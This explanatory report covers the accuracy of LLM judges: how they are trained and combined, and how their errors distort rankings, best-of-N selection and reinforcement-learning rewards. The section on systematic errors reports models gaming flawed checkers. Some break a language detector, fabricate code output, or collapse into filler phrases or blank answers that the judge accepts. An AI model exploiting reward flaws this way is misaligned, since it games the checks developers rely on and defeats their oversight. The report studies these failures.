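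A small judge may not need to start by imitating a stronger one, though developers often train judges this way. One version of TIR-Judge first learned from 10,000 judgments by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The "Zero" version instead alternated between reinforcement learning and further training on its own successful attempts, and did about as well.

Qian and colleagues used a different kind of training data for JudgePanel. They had several large models debate pairs of answers and kept about 8,500 transcripts in which the final verdict matched the label. They then trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, to write such a debate by itself, with three speakers, a discussion and a final ruling.

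One transcript asks how long twenty shirts would take to dry in the sun if five shirts take four hours. Both answers say 16 hours. The first speaker prefers answer B because it is clearer. The second points out that the shirts dry at the same time, so both answers are wrong. The third finds them equally good. After a discussion, the final judge agrees with the second speaker and declares a tie.

JudgePanel is then trained with reinforcement learning. It receives an outcome reward of 1 for a correct final verdict. For a wrong one, it still receives 0.7 if most speakers had been right just before the final ruling, 0.5 if most had been right at the start, and 0.3 if at least one had. Separate rewards cover the quality of the discussion, whether it was worth having, and the format. A program shifts weight towards whichever of these rewards is furthest below its target.

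JudgePanel judged 67.98% of JudgeBench pairs correctly in both orders, and 69.61% after additional training on a few hundred labelled examples from related datasets. To measure the effect of each kind of training, Qian and colleagues used RewardBench and RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices small differences in content.

| Training of Qwen3-14B | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.24 | 72.25 |
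| Labels only | 87.84 | 76.26 |
| One model's reasoning | 88.14 | 77.64 |
| Several models voting, no discussion | 88.50 | 78.56 |
| Full debates | 89.53 | 83.77 |
| Full debates, then reinforcement learning | 91.33 | 87.54 |

The debates helped most on RM-Bench, where the score was 5 points higher than with training on votes alone. Reinforcement learning added another 4 points there and about 2 on RewardBench. These are real gains for a fairly small model, but producing the debates required several large models.

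Human votes on Chatbot Arena determined the winners in JudgePanel's training data, so the winning answers are the ones people preferred and may not be correct. JudgePanel's JudgeBench score suggests that this did not do much harm, but a developer who wants a judge to pick correct answers still has good reason to prefer labels from answer keys or tests.

### Training a reward model

Developers can also train a reward model on pairs with known winners. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 62.29% on JudgeBench, while the model it was built from, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 40.86% as a prompted judge. The 21-point gap exaggerates the benefit, because random guessing would score 50% for the reward model but only 25% for a prompted judge under the swap rule.

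Skywork's trained judge, built from the same base model, scored 53.43%, so training accounts for roughly 13 of the 21 points. The rest come from the reward model being unaffected by the order of the answers.

A reward model takes little compute to run because it writes out no reasoning, but this also means it can't work through a problem step by step. It depends heavily on which answers were preferred in its training pairs. In figures that Xu and colleagues collected from earlier papers, Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model scored 93.8% on RewardBench but only 54.7% on PPE Correctness, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It scored 46.2% on the maths part of PPE Correctness.

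Krumdick and colleagues also tested reward models on their finance and maths questions. Some did no better than simple programs that count how many words an answer shares with the reference. Every judge given a human-written reference beat all the reward models.

### Panels and shared errors

A majority vote can correct a judge's mistake only if most of the other judges get that pair right. Suppose three judges are each right on 70% of pairs and their errors are independent. The chance that at least two of them are right is

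0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%

If the three judges always make the same mistakes, the vote is right 70% of the time, and the developer has paid three times as much for no gain in accuracy. Voting can even lower accuracy on pairs where each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, perhaps because the wrong answer is especially convincing. If each has a 40% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority is right 35% of the time.

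Models tend to share their mistakes, particularly the confident ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compares JEV with three inexpensive general-purpose judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). The judges marked essays, chatbot replies and other texts on individual criteria. On JEV's most confident errors, the other judges gave the same answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For Perplexity's Decider, another fast judge, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same companies didn't remove the problem.

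In that study, an error is a disagreement with human ratings. On most of the datasets with graded ratings, JEV and the three other judges were stricter on average than the human raters, so some of the shared errors may come from reading the scale differently. The percentages may be lower on objective pairs, but judges from different companies may not err independently there either.

Combining judges didn't help in AgentJudgeBench. On the hard tasks, the average of all six judges scored 82.5% with a reference, about the same as the best single judge. Without a reference, the average was 79.5%, compared with 79.8% for GPT-5.4 alone.

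A panel of copies of the same model can be less accurate than the model alone. On JudgeBench, ChatEval scored 34% using two copies of GPT-4o, while GPT-4o alone scored 50.86% with the plain prompt. Shared mistakes explain why discussion didn't raise the score, but not why the score fell by 17 points. Some of the drop may come from cases where ChatEval gave both answers the same score, since ties can count as failures under the swap rule.

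Panels also work less well when their members differ greatly in ability. *Who can we trust?* (2026) points out that a simple average of votes treats all judges as equally reliable. If a judge that is right on 96% of pairs joins two that are each right on 65%, and their errors are independent, the majority is right on only 86%, so the best judge would do better alone.

Weighted voting avoids this. For independent judges, the best weight for one that is right with probability p is

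w = ln(p / (1 − p))

The 96% judge gets a weight of 3.18 and a 65% judge gets 0.62. Five of the weaker judges, with a combined weight of 3.10, couldn't outvote the stronger one. Setting these weights requires labelled pairs similar to the ones the panel will judge. The formula also gives too much weight to judges that make the same errors.

A panel of strong and varied models can still be accurate. The large models whose debates trained JudgePanel together scored 94.5% on RewardBench, about 3 points more than JudgePanel. They took 2.9 minutes to judge 100 pairs, compared with 1.5 minutes for JudgePanel, and had 260 billion parameters in total, compared with its 14 billion.

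A cheaper way to combine judges is a cascade, in which a fast judge sees every case first and passes on only those where it has low confidence. In the rubric study, the general-purpose judges cost 16 to 325 times as much as JEV, so passing on fewer cases saves a lot of money. But cascades from JEV to these judges were at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, even when the researchers used the labels to choose the ideal cut-off. JEV did not pass on the cases it got wrong with high confidence, and the other judges would have got most of those wrong too.

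## How judge errors affect rankings, answer selection and training

When a judge compares two models by picking the better answer to each of many questions, random mistakes make the models look closer in quality than they are. The size of this effect can be calculated with simple algebra.

### What a weak judge does to a win rate

Let w be X's true win rate, meaning the share of questions on which X's answer really is the better one, and let a be the judge's single-order accuracy. The judge picks X either when X is better and the judge is right, or when Y is better and the judge is wrong. So

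observed win rate = wa + (1 − w)(1 − a) = ½ + (2a − 1)(w − ½)

If the judge is equally accurate whichever model wrote the better answer, X's lead over a 50% win rate is multiplied by 2a − 1, where a is the judge's accuracy. This factor is 0 for a judge that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect judge.

The table applies the formula to a true win rate of 70%. The accuracies of 0.67 and 0.96 come from tests on JudgeBench by Norman and colleagues, in which GPT-4o scored 0.67 and the best judges scored 0.96.

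| Judge's accuracy | Observed win rate when the true one is 70% | Comparisons needed, relative to a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 52.0% | about 100 times |
| 0.67 | 56.8% | about 9 times |
| 0.96 | 68.4% | about 1.2 times |

The last column follows from sampling error, which falls with the square root of the number of comparisons. If a judge with accuracy a reduces the lead to 2a − 1 times its true size, the tester needs 1/(2a − 1)² times as many comparisons to detect it, provided the models are close to evenly matched. With a perfect judge, the 5-point lead of a model whose true win rate is 55% exceeds the 95% margin of error after about 380 comparisons. The 67% judge needs about 3,300 and the 55% judge about 38,000.

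So a weak judge can still rank two models correctly if the tester has enough questions, and a tester who knows a can use the formula to estimate w from the observed win rate. But on average, the observed win rate cannot exceed a. A model that always gave the better answer would appear to win 67% of its comparisons under the 67% judge.

All of this holds only if the judge's errors are unrelated to which model wrote the answer. When the judge is more lenient with one model than another, extra questions only make the tester more confident in the wrong result.

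### How a change of judge reordered five models

That condition failed in a test that Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) reported in *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*. The test used Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. A mathematician with doctoral-level training reviewed every problem, edited 647 and set aside 247 that a judge couldn't mark against an exact answer. Five models then answered the remaining 4,181.

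Two judges, both given the reference answers, marked the solutions. One was Omni-Judge, a small model that the Omni-MATH team trained for this purpose, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

| Model | Score under Omni-Judge | Score under GPT-5 mini | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% | +1.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% | +6.5 |
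| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% | +5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% | +4.4 |

Gemini 3 Pro ranks third when Omni-Judge grades the answers and first when GPT-5 mini does. The margins of error are only about one point, so a larger set of problems wouldn't have fixed the ranking. GPT-5's score hardly changed between the two judges, which suggests that GPT-5 mini didn't favour it for being from the same family.

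To find out which judge was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 answers by GPT-5 on which the judges disagreed. In 14 cases the problem or its reference answer was faulty. Leaving those out, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the disagreements, usually because it misjudged whether two expressions were equal. Some of these cases were easy, such as a fraction that one side had simplified. Others were hard. In one, the reference answer and GPT-5's answer were

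⌈n(n + 1)/3⌉ and Σ min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1), summed over i from 1 to n

which are the same number for every n, though it takes a proof to show it.

The 96.4% covers only the answers on which the two judges disagreed. These made up 8% of GPT-5's answers, so Omni-Judge was wrong on about 7% of all GPT-5's answers, plus any that both judges got wrong. Errors at this rate changed the ranking because they affected the models' scores differently. On GPT-5's answers, the errors nearly cancelled out. The two judges' scores for GPT-5 differ by only about 44 answers, so Omni-Judge must have rejected about 191 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted and accepted about 147 that GPT-5 mini rejected. On Gemini's answers, the errors were mostly in one direction.

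For all five models, the two judges' scores differed most on the hardest quarter of the problems. Ballon and colleagues conclude that benchmarks need better judges as their problems get harder. Both judges could compare each answer with a known solution, which is easier than judging without one.

### How a judge sets a benchmark's ceiling

When a judge marks answers one at a time, the observed score depends on two rates: the share of correct answers it accepts (TPR) and the share of incorrect answers it accepts (FPR). For a model that is right on a share p of the questions,

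observed score = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p

The difference TPR − FPR is called the Youden index, or J. It has the same role here as 2a − 1 has for win rates, and the two are equal when half the answers are correct.

Suppose a benchmark's judge accepts 94% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones. A model that is right 90% of the time scores 85.6%, one that is right 96% of the time scores 90.6%, and one that never makes a mistake scores 94%. Scores therefore level off below 100% however good the models become, which looks just like a limit on the models' ability.

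Faulty questions further lower the highest score a model can get, because judges rarely detect them. Of the problems that Ballon and colleagues set aside, 61 had come with a diagram in the original contest. On 28 of these, GPT-5 correctly replied that it didn't have enough information. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. On a problem that asked for an estimate, GPT-5's answer would have earned 18.44 of 20 points under the contest's own rule, but the judge marked it wrong because it didn't match the exact value.

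A better judge can also lower a better model's score when the reference answer is wrong. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists four pairs, but m = 9 and n = 2 also work, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 described the complete set. The judge, GPT-5 mini, had instructions to treat the reference as correct, so it marked GPT-5's answer wrong.

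### Choosing one answer from many

A judge's errors also limit best-of-N selection, in which it picks the one answer to keep. A small example shows how much.

If a model is right 40% of the time and its attempts are independent, a perfect selector choosing among N answers succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6^N, the chance that at least one answer is correct. An imperfect judge might accept 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, with random errors, and pick one of the accepted answers at random. If it rejects them all, it picks any answer.

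| Answers generated | Perfect selector | This judge | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 54% | 40% |
| 4 | 87% | 64% | 40% |
| 8 | 98% | 67% | 40% |
| 16 | almost 100% | 67% | 40% |

The judge stops improving at 67%, because that is the share of accepted answers that are correct:

0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.36 / 0.54

Going from 8 answers to 16 doubles the computation but does not improve accuracy. The remaining errors come from wrong answers that the judge accepts, and a larger pool also contains more of these.

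Selection can keep improving for longer when the judge gives graded scores, because it can pick the highest-scoring answer instead of any acceptable one. Its accuracy then depends on whether the very highest scores go to correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes a similar theoretical result, in which the accuracy that selection can reach depends on how the judge performs when it accepts almost no wrong answers. Tests with only a few candidates can't predict that accuracy.

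Accuracy on pairs also overstates how well a judge will choose from a larger set. A judge that prefers the correct answer to any one wrong answer 90% of the time would prefer it to all of seven wrong answers only 48% of the time (0.9⁷) if the comparisons were independent. The real drop should be smaller, because a correct answer that looks convincing next to one wrong answer will usually look convincing next to the others. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that the accuracy of judges of research agents dropped when they had to pick the verified answer from a set with four to seven faulty ones.

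### Comparing judges with a perfect selector

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much of the possible gain a judge captures. He calls this the recovery rate:

recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best pick − random pick)

Each term is the average quality of the chosen answers. In the example above, the judge's recovery with four answers is (64 − 40) / (87 − 40), or 51%.

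The main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four answers each. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100, and the highest-scoring answer won. GPT-5 recovered only 21.0% of the possible gain. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

The quality scores in that test are subjective, so a judge with different preferences would have lower recovery without being wrong. But recovery was not much better on mathematics, where the labels record only whether an answer is correct. It was about 30% on 512 problems with 32 attempts each.

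The usual check, correlation with the reference scores across all answers, would have made GPT-5 look more useful than it was. That correlation was 0.47, but among answers to the same prompt it was only 0.27. Part of the overall correlation came from distinguishing prompts that got good answers from prompts that got poor ones, which doesn't help in choosing between four answers to one prompt. Easy comparisons can also hide the problem. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, recovery rose from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at separating the other four.

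Ties explain some of the loss. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two answers to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time, so the program had to choose between them at random. On a set of 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 to compare the two answers directly raised recovery from 21% to 61%. With four answers, though, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer once and used more than twice as many tokens. That test had only 40 prompts for GPT-5, and recovery from separate scores was 80%, compared with 21% on the 7,000 pairs, so the two sets of prompts clearly differed.

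Better judges recover more of the gain that perfect selection would give over random selection. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, recovery ranged from 18.6% for Llama 3.3 70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2. Recovery as low as Llama's is not unusual for older models. In *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025), a contest entry that generated critical questions about arguments, a small Gemma 2 judge beat random selection by 3.4 points, compared with 34.2 for a perfect selector.

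Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. Two open models picked the best of 4 to 40 answers to medical and scientific questions, and their picks beat a single answer in all 32 comparisons. The average gain rose from 7.8 points with 4 answers to 17.2 with 40, without the early levelling off seen in the yes-or-no example. But the judges had the advantage of scoring each answer against a rubric written for that question. Another model, GPT-oss 120B, graded the final choices. One of the judges, GPT-oss 20B, is a smaller model from the same family, so some of the gain may reflect preferences that the judges and the grader share.

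A judge can also choose answers less accurately than a simple rule would. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026), a judge choosing among four answers to each of 30 questions was right on 3. Always taking the first answer would have been right on 4, and taking the most common answer on 6. Differences of one to three questions could easily be luck, but taking the most common answer requires nothing extra once the answers exist, so a judge should at least do better than that.

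### Wrong verdicts as wrong rewards

Reinforcement learning of the kind used to train TIR-Judge adjusts a model according to how each attempt's reward compares with the group's average. When a judge's verdict determines the reward, a wrong verdict can make the model more likely to produce a wrong answer.

Suppose a model makes four attempts and only the first is correct. With accurate rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first attempt gets an adjustment of about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. If the judge also accepts the second attempt, the rewards become 1, 1, 0 and 0. Both accepted attempts then get +1, so training strengthens the wrong one as much as the correct one.

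Over many attempts, such errors partly cancel out. If they depend only on whether an attempt is correct, the average reward is

FPR for an incorrect attempt, and FPR + J for a correct one

The judge's false positive rate (FPR) adds the same amount to the average reward of right and wrong attempts, so it cancels when training subtracts the group's average. The gap between the two average rewards is then scaled by the Youden index, J, which is the true positive rate minus the FPR. The same factor compresses benchmark scores. A judge that accepts 90% of correct attempts and 30% of incorrect ones has a J of 0.6, so the average gap in reward is 60% of what a perfect judge would give.

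According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), if J is above zero, correct attempts become more common and errors mainly slow the learning. If J is zero, training favors neither correct nor incorrect attempts. If J is negative, the model gets steadily worse.

Some experiments fit this well. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, which leaves a J of only 0.2. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. When the rewards were reversed on 50% of the questions, making J zero, the model learned nothing.

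Other models tolerated far fewer errors. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when the researchers reversed 30% of the rewards, even though J was still 0.4, a level at which the theory predicts only slower learning. The type of error also matters. In a programming experiment, the final score was 20.8 with no errors. With J at 0.3, it was 16.0 when most errors were correct programs being rejected and 14.6 when most were incorrect programs being accepted.

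That difference is a disadvantage for model judges, which tend to accept too many incorrect answers. On MATH-500, one model judge accepted 33.6% of incorrect answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, giving a J of 0.50. A simple program that compared final answers accepted no incorrect ones and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, giving a J of 0.90.

The evidence that training can tolerate reward errors also comes from a narrow set of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family. Rewards assigned at random raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, nearly as much as the 29.1 points from correct rewards. Researchers disagree about why, but one explanation is that the model had already seen the problems. When given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for more than half the set. A gain on such a benchmark is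 therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the rewards.

### Random and systematic errors

The theory treats errors as random, with a probability that depends only on whether the answer is correct. Real judges' errors also depend on other features of the answer. If a judge tends to accept answers that open with a confident phrase, the model being trained can learn to use that phrase.

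Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the difference by training Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can mark these perfectly, so they could add one kind of marking error at a time and still track the model's real accuracy. The percentages below come from Gupta and Joshi's account of this experiment, in which accuracy reached 85.6% when the marking had no errors.

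| Planted error | Result |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower learning, usually similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers written in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers that are nearly right | Accuracy stops rising early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops at 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls to 0.6% |

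Wrong rejections did limited harm because the model could learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo learned a cruder method, inserting repetitive English words that caused errors in the program that detects the language.

Wrong acceptances did lasting damage. A model that says "Certainly" can still do the sum properly, so its accuracy stalled but didn't fall. With "python" as the trigger, the model began writing code that it couldn't run and then made up the output. For the sum above it gave −33.054, when the answer is 79.637. To capture the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculate

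C(t) = average of A\* over the answers that contain t

Here t is the trigger, and A\* is the adjustment an answer would have received from perfect rewards. A negative C(t) means answers with the trigger are worse than average. Training collapsed when a trigger was common at the start and had a negative C(t). Rare triggers with a negative C(t) mostly disappeared before the model could exploit them.

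The checker's error rate before training was a poor guide to how good the trained model would be. In one test, the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct value. Halving that range to allow near misses on only one side reduced the checker's initial errors but made the trained model worse, probably because the rewards now pushed every answer in the same direction.

These were planted errors on simple sums, but training against real judges has failed in similar ways. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to accept empty opening phrases from explanations. By the end of training against this judge, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into blank answers that the judge accepted.

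### How accurate a judge needs to be for training

In one study in the survey, training with judges that were right at most 81% of the time made the model worse, and training with judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. This rough threshold doesn't necessarily apply to JudgeBench scores, because the study's judges graded single answers against a reference answer, while judges on JudgeBench choose between two answers without one.

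Above that threshold, a more accurate judge doesn't always train a better model. Zhang and colleagues compared true-or-false verdicts on each point of a rubric with ratings from 0 to 10. With GPT-oss 20B as the judge, the ratings agreed with the majority verdict of three stronger models less often than the true-or-false verdicts did. Yet models trained with the ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, by half a point to three points. Ratings produced fewer ties, so more groups of answers gave the model something to learn from.

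A judge may also become less accurate as training proceeds. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models' errors are harder to catch, so J could shrink as the model in training improves. Nobody has measured this directly for judges that have a reference answer. But in one medical study that Gupta and Joshi cover, a weak judge did get worse as training went on. The share of its newly credited rubric points that the answers hadn't earned rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend.

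Developers can adjust rewards for a judge's known error rates, as Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) do in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. But no one has shown that this stops a model from exploiting a systematic error. Occasional access to correct rewards works better. When Egashira and colleagues used the perfect checker on one training step in ten, models that had stalled went on improving. They had to use it on every second step to prevent the "python" collapse, and even then the model usually kept the trigger and learned to do the sum correctly alongside it.

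## Checking a judge before relying on it

A good benchmark score isn't enough reason to rely on a judge, because accuracy depends on the questions and on which model wrote the answers. Before using the verdicts for a real decision, a tester can check the judge on the material it will actually see:

1. Write down the decision and what counts as a correct answer.
2. Collect answers from the systems now under comparison, and label a random sample of them.
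3. Group the labelled cases by difficulty.
4. Show the judge every pair in both orders.
5. Measure its errors separately for each system.
6. Decide whether to use the judge alone, with an audit, or not at all.

### Defining the decision

Which errors matter depends on the decision the judge is used for. A developer comparing two models can use a judge that makes quite a few errors, as long as they don't favour either model. For best-of-N selection, the judge has to rank answers to the same question correctly. A company monitoring a live product for falling quality needs a judge whose error rates stay the same from month to month.

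The judge's prompt and the labels also have to define success in the same way. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) describes a case where they didn't, from τ-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents handle customers' requests under a written policy. An agent succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o's success rate was 9.0 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but the judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead.

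The policy barred agents from calling a software tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule 7.4 times per successful retail conversation, and GPT-4o 0.5 times. The database check didn't cover the rule, but the judge was asked whether the agent had followed the policy. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in 31.7% of its rejections of successful conversations by Claude and in none of those by GPT-4o. The rule therefore explains part of the reversal, though probably not all. GPT-6 Sol may have been right about the policy, but a company that cared only about correct orders would have picked the worse agent by relying on its judgments.

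### Labelled cases from the current systems

Running a judge on more unlabelled pairs can't reveal whether it is biased. If longer answers keep winning, they may be better, or the judge may favour length. According to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), comparison verdicts alone can't distinguish these two explanations. A tester also needs either true labels or an assumption about the bias.

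The labelled answers should come from the systems that the decision is about. As a judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much worse on JudgeBench pairs of its own answers than on pairs of GPT-4o's, so a judge's accuracy on one model's answers may be a poor guide to its accuracy on another's. Some teams periodically rerun the judge on a fixed set of labelled answers, which can reveal a change in the judge, such as an unannounced update by its provider. But as Li points out, this check misses errors that only a new system's answers would cause.

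Grouping the cases by difficulty keeps good results on easy questions from hiding failures on hard ones. One measure of difficulty is the share of other models that solve the question, but its effect on the judge is hard to predict. In Li's data on web agents, judges accepted 12.4% of failed attempts at tasks that no other agent had completed, and 23% to 26% at tasks that at least one had. The pattern was the opposite for coding agents, with judges accepting far fewer failed attempts at problems that many other agents had solved.

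Expert labels can be very expensive. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. Its method tries to choose a more informative sample of cases to label. It draws 20 random samples and measures how well the judge's scores agree with other models' scores in each. People then label the sample whose level of agreement is closest to the level across all the cases.

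The method needed 32.5% fewer labels than random selection to estimate how closely a judge's scores track human scores. It did less well at deciding whether a judge's reliability was above a set threshold, where it beat random selection about 65% of the time. It also depends on other models' scores, so errors that the models share could distort its results. The methods described below for correcting a success rate are simplest to use with a random sample.

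### How many pairs to label

To find out whether a judge does better than guessing, a tester needs roughly

n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

pairs. Here p₀ is the accuracy the tester wants to rule out, and p₁ is the accuracy the judge really has. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

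| Single-order accuracy to rule out | Judge's true accuracy | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | about 50 |
| 50% | 60% | about 200 |
| 50% | 55% | about 780 |
| 85% | 90% | about 360 |

Distinguishing a judge that is right 60% of the time from one that is guessing takes about 200 pairs of answers. Showing each pair in both orders doesn't double the sample. A tester who wants a separate conclusion about hard questions needs about 200 pairs from hard questions.

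A judge that is right 60% of the time beats chance, but it shrinks one model's measured lead over another to a fifth of its true size. A tester should therefore set the threshold p₀ at the lowest accuracy that would still be useful for the decision.

### Five basic checks

Norman and colleagues propose a "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol" with five steps:

1. Correct for chance. Report Cohen's kappa, or a similar measure, as the main result alongside raw agreement.
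2. Swap positions. Show each pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the test at least three times, with temperature 0 and without reusing stored replies.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one with labels based on preference and one with labels based on correctness.
5. Check stable judges for bias. If the reliability across repeated runs is above 0.95, make sure that the position bias is below 0.10.

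The last step catches judges that are stable but biased, such as Qwen 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash also failed it, with a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. Correcting for chance matters most on MT-Bench, where raw agreement averaged 38.6 points higher than kappa.

These checks are easy to run and catch some poor judges, but they aren't strict enough for hard questions. A position bias just under 0.10 means the judge picks one position almost 60% of the time. Even a low bias doesn't guarantee stable verdicts, so a tester should also report the flip rate.

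The protocol also sets no minimum accuracy, and a judge can pass it without being tested on any answers from the tester's own systems. A judge that passes once may not pass later, because providers can change a hosted model without notice. The results from Norman and colleagues cover only five weeks.

### Correcting a judged success rate

When a judge marks answers one at a time, a tester who knows its error rates can work back from the judged success rate to the true one. The judged rate equals FPR + J × true rate, where J is the Youden index (TPR − FPR), so

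true rate = (judged rate − FPR) / J

Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, which gives a J of 0.6. If this judge accepts 66% of a model's answers, the true success rate is (66 − 30) / 0.6, or 60%. If it accepts 84%, the true rate is 90%. The judge overstates success rates below 75% and understates higher ones.

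In practice, the tester has to estimate TPR and FPR from labelled answers, which adds uncertainty. The 95% margin of error is roughly

(1.96 / J) × √( p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ )

Here p is the judged rate on n answers, θ is the corrected rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers in the labelled set. Suppose the judge accepts 66% of 1,000 answers, and the tester has 100 correct and 100 incorrect labelled answers. The corrected rate is 60%, give or take 9.7 points. Without the correction, the tester would report 66%, give or take 2.9 points, and that interval would miss the true rate.

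Lee and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true success rates, using this judge and these sample sizes. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected ones almost never did, except at a few of the 21 rates.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction is unreliable when J is small. If J is 0.1, the correction multiplies every error in the judged rate by ten.

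The correction can also waste labels. If the tester had ignored the judge and had experts mark 200 random answers from the model instead, the margin would have been 6.8 points. Lee and colleagues calculated that if half the model's answers are correct, and the judge is equally good at accepting correct answers and rejecting incorrect ones, the judge has to be right at least 85% of the time to be worth using. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons.

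### When the errors change with the system

The Rogan-Gladen correction works only if the judge has the same TPR and FPR on the new answers as on the labelled ones. Lee and colleagues consider this a reasonable assumption when the judge and the prompt stay the same. The correction then still works if the share of correct answers changes. But if the new answers come from a different model, their mistakes may be harder for the judge to spot, which would change its FPR.

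Suppose the old and new versions of a model are both right 60% of the time. The judge accepts 90% of the correct answers from each, but it accepts 30% of the old version's wrong answers and 45% of the new version's. It therefore accepts 66% of the old version's answers and 72% of the new version's, so the new version appears to be 6 points better. Correcting the new score with the old error rates gives (72 − 30) / 0.6, or 70%. This increases the false gain from 6 points to 10, because the correction divides it by J, which is 0.6 here.

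Li measured how much this matters for coding agents, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from software projects on GitHub. An agent writes a patch (a change to the code), and the project's tests check whether it fixes the issue. Li took 35 public submissions that used different models or settings in the same simple framework, mini-SWE-agent, and selected 250 of the issues.

Four judges read each issue and patch and decided whether the patch resolved the issue. They couldn't run any code. Claude Opus 5.5 became unavailable before finishing, so the main results cover the other three judges and 8,743 patches.

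| Judge | Wrong patches accepted, median agent | Range across agents | Correct patches rejected, median agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% | 22.2% |

The judges accepted a larger share of wrong patches from better agents. After allowing for differences between issues, the false acceptance rate was 21 to 26 points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and the false acceptance rate for its patches averaged 0.82. Judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' correct patches, but this increase was smaller, so J fell as agents improved. Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern on CodeJudgeBench.

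Li later repeated the test on eight submissions that used another framework, OpenHands, and found an average correlation of 0.94. That supports the result, although both tests used the same judges and issues.

To see how this affects a release decision, Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions in advance, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and compared each pair using three judges, for a total of 60 comparisons. On average, the judges' estimate of the difference in success rates was 3.8 points away from the difference measured by the tests. When Li corrected the new version's score with error rates measured on the old version, the average error rose to 19.5 points, and 59 of the 60 comparisons became less accurate.

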